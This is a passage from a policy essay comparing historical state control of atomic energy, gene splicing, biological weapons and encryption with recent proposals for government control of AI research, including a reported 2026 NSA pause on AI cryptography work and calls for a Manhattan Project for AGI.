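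The letter is famous partly because the government publicized it. Officials inserted a mimeographed copy into many early printings of the Smyth Report, the official account of the project. Wellerstein calls this a sort of self-justification, because few people would argue with a famous pacifist who had thought the bomb necessary. So the story that a scientist's warning produced the bomb was convenient for the people who built it.

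Gosling writes that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Einstein later said that if he had known this, he "would have never lifted a finger" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*). The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested its first bomb in July. This is the case's best support for the fear that a state program will outlast the threat that justified it.

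### The campaign on behalf of humanity

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and to begin talks on international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

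On June 11, 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made a similar appeal in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The physicist James Franck chaired their committee, which included Szilard. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, and to seek "an effective international control of the means of nuclear warfare". The appeal did not persuade Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, or his advisers, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011).

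Yet even this warning included an argument from national interest. Franck's committee wrote that if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start "to increase our headstart still further". An official who cared only about American power could have agreed with that sentence and ignored the rest.

After Hiroshima the scientists could campaign in public. About thirty of them went to Washington in the last three months of 1945 and gained influence far out of proportion to their number. In a 1946 letter for their emergency committee, Einstein wrote that nobody could fit atomic energy into "the outmoded concept of narrow nationalisms" (Raftery, in *U.S. Nuclear Energy*).

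For a few months governments seemed to agree. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for international action to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) notes that this was before the disarmament movement had much public influence. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say domestic pressure led President Harry Truman to commit to the principle of international action before his secretary of state had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. In December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject.

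The most detailed American plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after the two officials who led the committee behind it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote most of it. He and his colleagues thought that inspectors could never catch every violation, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's uranium mines and dangerous plants. It would spread the plants among countries so that no country would gain an advantage if the system collapsed. Countries could run their own power plants on "denatured" fuel, which they wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb.

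Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the United Nations, and Baruch changed it in ways that favored the United States. On June 14 he told the delegates, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, *The Quick and the Dead*, 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a plan that favored the Soviet Union.

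| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central measure | An international authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | The authority owns or manages dangerous plants, and private firms may mine and refine | All countries give up atomic weapons |
| Order of steps | The US hands over its bombs and plants in stages | A survey of Soviet resources comes first | The US destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
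| If a country cheats | Others still have plants on their own soil | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each country punishes violations under its own law, and the veto remains |

The survey gave the United States a hidden veto, because the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets at the start, while the Americans could have withdrawn later having given up very little. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the other delegates took as a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The two superpowers had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

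### Sears's explanation of the failure

Nathan Sears counted these negotiations as a failure of macrosecuritization, in which the national narrative prevailed over the one about humanity. Zaidi and Dafoe's history is relevant to each of his three variables.

The distribution of power was unstable. The war had destroyed Germany and Japan as great powers, the United States alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union was becoming more assertive toward Turkey and Iran. Many American officials thought their lead would last. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, usually estimated that the Soviets would need twenty years to catch up, so trading the lead away seemed unnecessary.

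Within the United States, people who presented atomic weapons as a security threat pushed for opposing policies. The scientists who supported international control had prestige, but Groves had access to secret information and could end an argument by telling opponents that they didn't know the facts. In January 1946 he told Congress that the choice was between an enforceable ban and American supremacy, and that if atomic weapons existed, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". The following month, newspapers revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Groves may have been the source of the story, though some historians suspect the FBI. Public support for international control fell, and the scientists became less willing to speak for it once they heard rumors of a congressional investigation.

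Truman was attracted to international control but had lost interest by the middle of 1946, when he decided that concessions would not restrain Moscow. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, puts more weight on leaders' beliefs. The author's summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, describes Truman as "only half persuaded" that the bomb called for extraordinary measures and says Stalin seems never to have considered them. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies and alliances depended on the bomb, and it had become very hard to give up.

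All three variables favored the same outcome, so the case is a poor test of any one of them. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". Officials also had cynical reasons to take part. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up the Acheson–Lilienthal committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy away from Congress, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Officials understood the scientists' appeal to humanity well enough to use it against a rival, so they had not simply misunderstood it.

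### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

While diplomats argued over international control, Congress had to decide who would run atomic energy in the United States. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have given the military a strong role. Many scientists thought this would cripple research, and the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how they became political activists during the dispute. They supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon that would have put a civilian commission in charge.

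The spy scandal nearly defeated the supporters of civilian control. Public opinion swung toward a strong military role, and Truman at first refused to support civilian control. But McMahon's bill survived with changes. It passed the House by 265 votes to 79 in July, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* went further than almost any other American control of a technology in peacetime. It established government control over the "production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and barred private citizens from owning it. Congress also banned patents on inventions useful only for making such material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation (*Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585*).

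The rules on information were even more unusual. Officials normally have to decide that a document is secret, but under the 1946 law, information about making atomic weapons or producing fissionable material was "Restricted Data" from the moment it existed, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers later called this "born secret". In principle, the rule covered an idea that a private physicist had worked out alone at home. The law also kept this information from Britain and Canada, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

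Secrecy had already damaged the government's judgment. Groves prevented Bush, Szilard and others from challenging his forecast of a long American monopoly. They expected it to last a few years, which turned out to be much closer. Military planners did not know how many bombs the United States had. In January 1946 one group drew up a war plan that needed 196 bombs, including reserves. The country had about seven at the end of that year.

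Civilian control was also incomplete. The president could order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, or authorize the forces to make their own (The President and the Bomb, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). Over the next decade, military officers gained a large say in the program, especially in weapons testing.

Congress first let companies build and run nuclear reactors, under license, in 1954. The government still owned the fuel, under a section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* headed "Government Ownership of All Special Nuclear Material". Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in 1964.

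### What the warnings changed

The six questions have different answers for the letter and for the later campaign.

| | The letter of 1939 | The campaign of 1945–46 |
|---|---|---|
| Who warned, and on whose behalf? | Szilard and Einstein, for countries that Germany threatened | Bohr, Franck's committee and many other scientists, for humanity |
| Who acted? | Roosevelt, then Bush and the Army | Truman, the State Department and Congress |
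| Stated reasons | Hitler might get the bomb first | Preventing atomic war, and "the common defense and security" |
| Scale of state control | The top step, a single state-run project | The same step, under a civilian commission |
| How long it lasted | The project outlived the German threat | Eight years for reactors and eighteen for fuel; the weapons monopoly never ended |
| Without the warning | Probably a bomb project anyway, perhaps later | Almost certainly a state monopoly, perhaps under the military |

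The scientists' campaign can't have caused the takeover, because the Army had already been in control for three years when the public first heard of the bomb. The government already owned the plants and the material, and the May–Johnson bill would also have kept them under government ownership. The campaign did influence who managed the monopoly, which is a precedent for the view that AI warnings could determine which agency takes charge of AI.

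The scientists' preferred remedy for the danger was public ownership. They wanted an international authority with more power over mines and factories than most national governments had, and at home they backed a law that gave the state ownership of fissionable material. This gives the owners of a risky technology a reason to be nervous about such campaigns, although in 1946 there were no private owners to dispossess.

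The 1939 letter is better evidence that warnings lead to state control, though it only helped start the process. Because it warned about a rival, it supports the claim that race framing leads to state control more than the claim that warnings of catastrophe do. Szilard took part in both efforts, and he got much more of what he wanted from the warning about Germany.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

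Nobody was selling atomic energy in 1942. The government created the industry rather than seizing it from owners, so its monopoly in 1946 displaced no existing business. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, already have owners and investors, who would resist a seizure.

The bomb also needed public money, as Leicht noted. The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion and employed almost 130,000 people at its peak. No company would have paid for that, since the armed forces were the only buyers. In wartime, Roosevelt could spend that much in secret and ask scientists to leave their universities for the desert.

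The bomb also required material that was extremely hard to produce. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and Gosling reports that one laboratory instrument available in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate a single gram. More than 90% of the project's cost went into factories and fissionable material. A government could therefore control the bomb by guarding a few enormous plants. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that a thief can copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how people looking for an equivalent of fissile material usually choose the advanced chips that train and run the models. Those chips are hard to make, but they also have millions of ordinary uses.

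Some differences between AI and atomic energy make a government takeover of AI more likely. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can survive an attack and strike back, more nuclear weapons add little, while the strategic value of AI has no obvious limit. A government might therefore want control of AI for longer. Other differences make warnings about AI less likely to work as intended. In 1946 people had seen photographs of two destroyed cities, and most scientists who understood the bomb agreed on what it could do, yet the scientists still couldn't get the great powers to act in humanity's interest.

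The scarcity of uranium didn't protect the American monopoly for long, either. In December 1945 Groves claimed that a trust set up by the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's uranium output. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb less than four years later.

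## Gene splicing, biological weapons and encryption

The history of the atomic bomb involved frightened scientists, a wartime enemy and an expensive weapon, so it is hard to tell which of these led the state to get involved. Other technologies help separate these factors. Biologists warned loudly about gene splicing without naming an enemy. Governments banned biological weapons, but one government secretly kept making them. The US government claimed control of encryption even though the people developing it had raised little alarm about its dangers.

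### Gene splicing and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal *Science*. They asked biologists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that pays for much of America's medical research, to set up a committee and write guidelines. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".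 Biologists appear to have observed the pause almost everywhere.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. The organizers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological warfare. The participants still disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable if someone in their laboratories fell ill, which seems to have persuaded some of the doubters. The next day, nearly everyone agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those they judged more dangerous. The riskiest permitted work would need sealed laboratories and bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait.

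The NIH issued its guidelines on gene splicing in June 1976. Scientists who broke them could lose their grants. Companies didn't have to follow the guidelines but generally did, and a private biotechnology industry developed under them.

The biologists couldn't fully control how others responded to their warning. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. In Congress, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission with the power to license the research. Universities and scientific societies lobbied against his bill and similar ones, and none became law. The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978, as experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than Berg's group had feared.

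A public warning from leading scientists, along with a pause and a request for rules, led to conditions on grants. One likely reason is that the scientists named no enemy. They described a risk, in Corry's sense, and an accident would harm whoever was nearby, so officials had no rival to compete with.

Berg's group also asked for something that a civilian agency, the NIH, already had the power to do. The NIH knew the scientists, funded their work and wanted it to continue. The atomic scientists of 1945 had made specific requests too, but no agency could give them international control of uranium. Someone who only warns officials that a technology might kill everyone leaves open how they will respond and which of them will take charge.

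But the scientists' choice of words may have mattered less than the lack of military demand. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, so the American military wasn't seeking control of gene splicing. The Soviet armed forces did want it. Soviet leaders approved a secret program to apply molecular biology to weapons, in a decree that historians usually date to 1973, a year before Berg's letter. The state already owned all Soviet science, so the comparison is about military control rather than ownership. The same technology went to a health agency in the United States and to weapons designers in the Soviet Union, and Berg's letter came too late to explain the difference.

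### The ban on biological weapons

Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because his advisers thought they were of little use. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew the national security adviser Henry Kissinger, had argued that they added nothing to America's nuclear weapons. He also argued that they might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill very large numbers of people, which the United States, with the most expensive weapons, had good reason to discourage.

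The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

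The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors, along with the United States and Britain, and it broke the treaty from the start. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, had told the leadership that the country was falling behind in molecular biology and that the new science could produce new weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. At its height in the 1980s, the whole program employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on the kind of antibiotic-resistant bacteria that Berg's group had asked biologists not to make.

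In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons program, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had existed.

The Soviet program is weaker evidence than it first appears that limits push dangerous work into state programs. The largest secret biological weapons program in history did follow a treaty that forbade the work and led honest countries to stop, but Soviet leaders seem to have wanted biological and chemical weapons with or without a ban. The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since the 1920s. It also built up about 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons, by Russia's later count, in decades when no treaty forbade countries to make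 them.

The treaty probably did affect how the Soviet program worked, since it gave Moscow a reason to hide the program behind a civilian front. It may also have made cheating more attractive, because a country gains more from a weapon that its rivals have given up. But many Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too, so they would not have expected much of an advantage.

The premise is about a law that removes private developers but exempts security agencies. The Biological Weapons Convention applied to governments, and there were no private weapon makers for it to remove. It worked roughly as intended in the United States. The army destroyed its stocks, and part of Fort Detrick, the center of the old program, became a cancer research laboratory.

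The treaty's exception for protective work is closer to what the premise describes. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the work defensive, and it may have been, but no outsider could check. A limit on AI companies that exempted "defensive" research by intelligence agencies would have the same problem.

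Nathan Sears chose biological weapons as one of his cases, and his theory suggests why governments agreed on a treaty in 1972 after failing in 1946. All three of his variables were more favorable. The two superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces, so neither had a temporary lead to protect. Those pressing for a ban in Washington had access to the White House. The weapons had few committed defenders, and Nixon saw little value in them. In the treaty's preamble, its members use the language of humanity securitization, saying they are acting "for the sake of all mankind".

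On the same theory, the treaty failed where it mattered most because Soviet leaders still saw the Americans as rivals, and funded a biological weapons program to compete with them even after signing a text about mankind. The result is better than the complete failure over atomic energy, but it also shows that governments find it easiest to act for humanity when they are giving up something they don't much want, and few governments think of AI that way.

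### Encryption before 2000

Encryption turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, dominated US encryption research until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap, and academic interest grew quickly.

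In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, without mentioning where he worked. He warned that discussing encryption research at international meetings might break the law on arms exports. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Hellman read his students' papers for them at a conference that October, because the university could defend him more easily. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

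The agency itself was also trying to restrict the field. It questioned whether the civilian National Science Foundation should fund research on codes. In 1978 the government placed secrecy orders on two inventions, one of them by a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, who could have gone to prison for discussing his own work. It withdrew both orders after protests. Bobby Inman, the agency's director, wanted legal power over cryptography similar to what the atomic energy laws gave over nuclear research. He settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send the agency their papers before publication.

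Inman warned of a danger to American intelligence. If academics published good codes, foreign governments would use them, and the NSA would be able to read less. The academics mostly warned that ordinary people and businesses had too little protection, and Hellman and Diffie complained that the government's encryption standard was too weak. The state tried to take control of a technology that its developers wanted more people to use.

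The government already had a strong legal tool because it classed encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles, so companies needed a license to export it. In the early 1990s the rules made it easy to export only software with keys so short that a determined attacker could try them all. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program for encrypting email. After copies spread abroad, prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Officials had not needed to warn about survival to get these powers. Clerks applied the rules to encryption because it was on the list, which broadly fits McDonald's account of bureaucratic routine.

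The speeches came when officials wanted to extend their control to encryption at home. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authorization could obtain both halves and listen in. Officials said that without it, terrorists and drug dealers could talk in secret. Civil liberties groups, technology companies and most of the public objected. The scheme was voluntary, almost nobody outside the government bought the phones, and the government abandoned it within a few years. In the terms of securitization theory, speakers with plenty of authority made a securitizing move and their audience rejected it.

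The export controls lasted longer. The White House gave up most of them in January 2000, when new rules let companies sell ordinary encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Several pressures had built up:

- Shopping and banking on the internet needed strong encryption, and American companies were losing sales to foreign ones. A 1999 survey by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.
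- Federal judges had ruled that computer code was a form of speech, which threatened the legal basis of the controls.
- A majority of the House of Representatives had put their names to a bill that would have loosened the controls anyway.
- In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, most of whose members had received secret briefings, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It added that people could debate the question properly without knowing the secrets.

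The last point made it harder for officials to end an argument by appealing to secret facts, as Groves had done.

The government did retreat, but only from the controls that the public could see. After losing the argument over licenses, the NSA found other ways to get some of what it wanted. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA program, costing about $250 million a year, that included covert efforts to influence the design of commercial products.

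### The NSA and AI cryptography research in 2026

The dispute returned in 2026, this time over research into breaking codes. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that they had promptly told the government, that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer federal standards designed to withstand quantum computers were not affected.

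According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the matter began with private talks in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office that tests models, that their work was advancing faster than they had expected. The administration asked the companies to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results.

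VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had paused, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that all three had. One of them said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, and both said that Google's research had almost stopped in November. The joint statement doesn't announce a pause, but says that the companies restricted access to their findings, kept their methods private, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

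On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This seems to conflict with the other reports, unless the agency meant AI in general. The most likely explanation seems to be that the pause applied only to code-breaking. Sam Altman nearly confirmed this when he told a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" and that the government was right to decide how companies did such work and who saw the results.

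The agency was also considering permanent rules, under which people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography and the NSA might get the first look at any important finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The US government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers feared losing access to their own work if the government classified it. That would be very close to the "born secret" rule of 1946, and to what Inman had wanted in the 1970s.

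### Whether a pause could work

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, takes a middle position in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She welcomes closer coordination among AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. She thinks researchers should be careful about how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond. But she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. People trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less research gives them less reason to trust it. She also doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories.

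Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article's point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies had reportedly just paused such research, so the citation reads like a polite objection.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters more bluntly that the government was "nationalising AI-enabled encryption research" and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". "Nationalising" is too strong a word for a request and some draft rules, since the companies still own their models and employ the researchers. "Soft nationalization" would be a fairer description if the clearances became compulsory.

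His point about monopoly is a strong argument against permanent control but a weaker one against a short delay. Anthropic and OpenAI said that they would move their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, and a pause of a few months could help if it gave everyone else time to do the same. But it would have to be short. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. A pause would also stop the work of people who would otherwise find the next weakness in time to fix it.

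Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also objects to the choice of agency, arguing that the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology should speak for the government on such matters. The NSA both makes and breaks codes, so it can have reasons to keep a weakness secret. Biologists in 1975 dealt with an agency that wanted their research to flourish. The AI companies dealt with a civilian office as well as the NSA, but the NSA had more expertise and, it seems, more influence.

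The controls of the 1990s failed largely because companies wanted to sell encryption worldwide. Few companies want to sell code-breaking, so fewer have a reason to oppose the new controls. The research also depends on powerful models that a handful of companies own, whereas Hellman's students needed little equipment. For both reasons, the NSA may find it easier to maintain controls this time, at least until foreign models become as capable.

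### What caused the control in each case

| | Gene splicing | Biological weapons | Encryption before 2000 | AI cryptography in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned, and on whose behalf? | Berg and other biologists, for laboratory workers and the public | Meselson and other scientists, for people everywhere | Mainly officials, for the nation | AI companies, in private, for everyone who relies on the internet |
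| Who acted? | The NIH | Nixon, and separately the Soviet leadership | The NSA, the State Department and the White House | The NSA |
| Stated reasons | Laboratory safety | The good of mankind; Moscow denied having a program | Foreign intelligence, and later crime and terrorism | National security and foreign spies |
| Scale of state control | Conditions on public grants | The US closed its state program and the Soviet Union enlarged its own | Limits on access and export | A reported request to pause, with limits on access under discussion |
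| How long? | The strictest rules lasted a few years | The Soviet program went on for about two decades after signature | More than twenty years | Since about October 2026 |
| Without the warning | Probably no rules so early | Perhaps no US ban; probably the same Soviet program | Much the same | Probably similar control, once the NSA found out |

The last column is the hardest to judge. The companies told officials about a dangerous ability and the officials restricted the research, roughly as we would expect from the argument about warnings. The officials also changed what was said to be under threat. The companies had reported a problem for everyone who uses the internet, but the NSA worried about what China might steal. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that when the government went public on December 2, it said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".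 Yet the text the NSA published opens with the statement that the United States "has long led the world" in advanced technology.

But the companies gave a confidential technical report, and the NSA didn't need a warning about extinction to care about it. The agency had been trying to control research on codes since before any of these companies existed. The disclosure probably determined when the agency acted, because it might not otherwise have known what unreleased models could do. Companies that wanted to avoid state control could in theory have kept quiet, but then the government and everyone else would have had less time to replace the codes.

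## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI

The NSA wanted a say over one narrow kind of AI research. Since 2024, some people have proposed that the US government take charge of AGI as a whole, usually with the Manhattan Project as the model. They put their reasons in writing, so readers can check whether they were responding to safety warnings or something else.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays arguing that AGI was probably a few years away and that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person, would soon follow. The essays reached readers well outside the AI industry. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported his warning that American laboratories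 would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

*Situational Awareness* predicts, in its chapter "The Project", "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. It expects officials to become alarmed first, perhaps because a model helps a novice make a biological weapon or hacks critical systems by itself, or because someone discovers Chinese spies inside the laboratories. The leading companies would then "voluntarily" merge their efforts, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

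Aschenbrenner doesn't think the government would have to own the companies. It might contract with them, as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them. This resembles soft nationalization but goes further, because national security officials would direct a single project.

He gives several reasons for putting the government in charge. Spies could steal anything a startup built. No chief executive should have sole command of what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. The armed forces would need superintelligence for defense, and only a government could enforce rules on other countries. He also doubts that companies can deal with the danger of losing control of AI. They admit that their products could cause a catastrophe, he writes, but they haven't shown the competence or seriousness needed, and regulation would be too slow for a crisis that changes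 every week.

The best-known call for a state project, Aschenbrenner's, does include a safety warning. But he recommended state control himself, so nobody had to misunderstand the warning to reach that conclusion.

In his own account, warnings play only a small part in getting the government to act. He recalls that people dismissed Szilard's early alarm about the atomic bomb, and that the government acted only after experiments persuaded most of the scientists. He expects the same with AI, and thinks the government would obviously step in if a laboratory built superintelligence tomorrow.

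Part of what he predicted happened in 2026, when Mythos alarmed officials. But in December of that year the companies were still competing with one another, and Congress had not approved trillions of dollars for chips.

### Whether the prediction helps to make itself true

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", yet he also calls the project "the only sane one" of the available options. In July 2024 the researcher Gideon Futerman argued that the essay also made a national project more likely by telling influential readers that one was inevitable.

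Futerman used Nathan Sears's distinction between securitization for the nation and for humanity. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and 6 of "humanity". Of its 7 uses of "existential", 3 referred to a race with China and only 1 clearly referred to a danger AGI posed to everyone. Aschenbrenner had therefore chosen the narrative under which, in Sears's cases, cooperation tends to fail. Futerman complained that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in AI development in a few words and never seriously considered a joint international project.

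He also used Aschenbrenner's cost estimates to argue against a government project. He argued that if only a government can afford to build AGI, then AGI will come later without a government project, and the world will have more time to prepare. Private investors have since weakened this argument by paying for much larger data centers than most people expected in 2024.

Futerman's readers raised several objections:

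- Aschenbrenner had ignored the alternatives, but it didn't follow that any of them would work. Futerman hadn't shown why governments would accept a narrative about humanity this time.
- Futerman had written that the national narrative was "definitionally" dangerous, because Sears defines macrosecuritization failure to include a failure to reduce the danger. A definition can't prove a fact about the world. Futerman agreed that he had put this badly.
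- Aschenbrenner believes that researchers could learn to control superintelligence in a matter of months, if the United States had a big enough lead. Someone who believes that has much less reason to want a pause.
- Republicans seemed likely to win the 2024 election, and some of them saw AI safety as a left-wing cause. National security officials might be the only people in Washington who would listen.

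Futerman replied to the last point that technical standards and testing don't depend on securitization, and that a national project could crowd them out. This is a good answer for someone who thinks ordinary regulation will be enough, but Aschenbrenner doesn't think it will.

The word counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasized, not whether he changed anyone's mind. Futerman's critique, like Leicht's essay of the following year, depends on an official having acted because of a prediction. The best candidate for such a case appeared four months later.

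### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended in its annual report that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the leading recommendation in the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024).

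The Commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to fund them. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defense supply system, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. The rating counts as compelled supply on the scale of state control, but it would mostly compel other firms to supply the AI companies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and pointed out that the original Manhattan Project had used contractors too.

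In the chapter, the Commission bases its case for the program on rivalry with China. It mentions safety mainly in a short passage on diplomacy, where it complains that China joins talks about AI risks but won't commit to limits on military AI. It doesn't present the danger of losing control of AI as a reason for a government project.

The chapter also does not show that China was trying to build AGI, although one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The chapter describes a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, large subsidies for chips, and military contracts for drones and surveillance. It finds the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. One of its sources estimated that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced chips, and the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba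 said that Chinese firms were at least two years behind in AI.

The Commission's report shows signs of haste. It refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". Its definition of AGI requires a system to be as good as people at everything and also better than the best of them. Critics compared the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, though it turned out to have four to the United States' dozens.

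The critics were right about the evidence, but the Commission's worry had some basis. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time. But a capable Chinese company is not the same as a Chinese government project to build AGI, and always assuming the worst would justify an American project whatever China did.

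Axios also asked Kuiken about people who feared that humans could lose control of AGI. He replied, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability", and added that there were risks to confront along the way. This roughly fits the argument about warnings, since he answered a question about humanity by comparing nations. But he had already proposed the project for another reason, so the exchange shows how an official can fit a warning into an existing position, not that the warning influenced him.

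Aschenbrenner may have had some influence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure a national project, reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and that his essay brought it into the mainstream. The Commission invoked the Manhattan Project five months after he did. But its chapter drew on a February 2024 hearing, before the essay came out, and Congress had created the Commission in 2000 to examine risks from China. It would probably have asked for a large AI program anyway, though perhaps without calling it a Manhattan Project.

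### What the Genesis Mission centralizes

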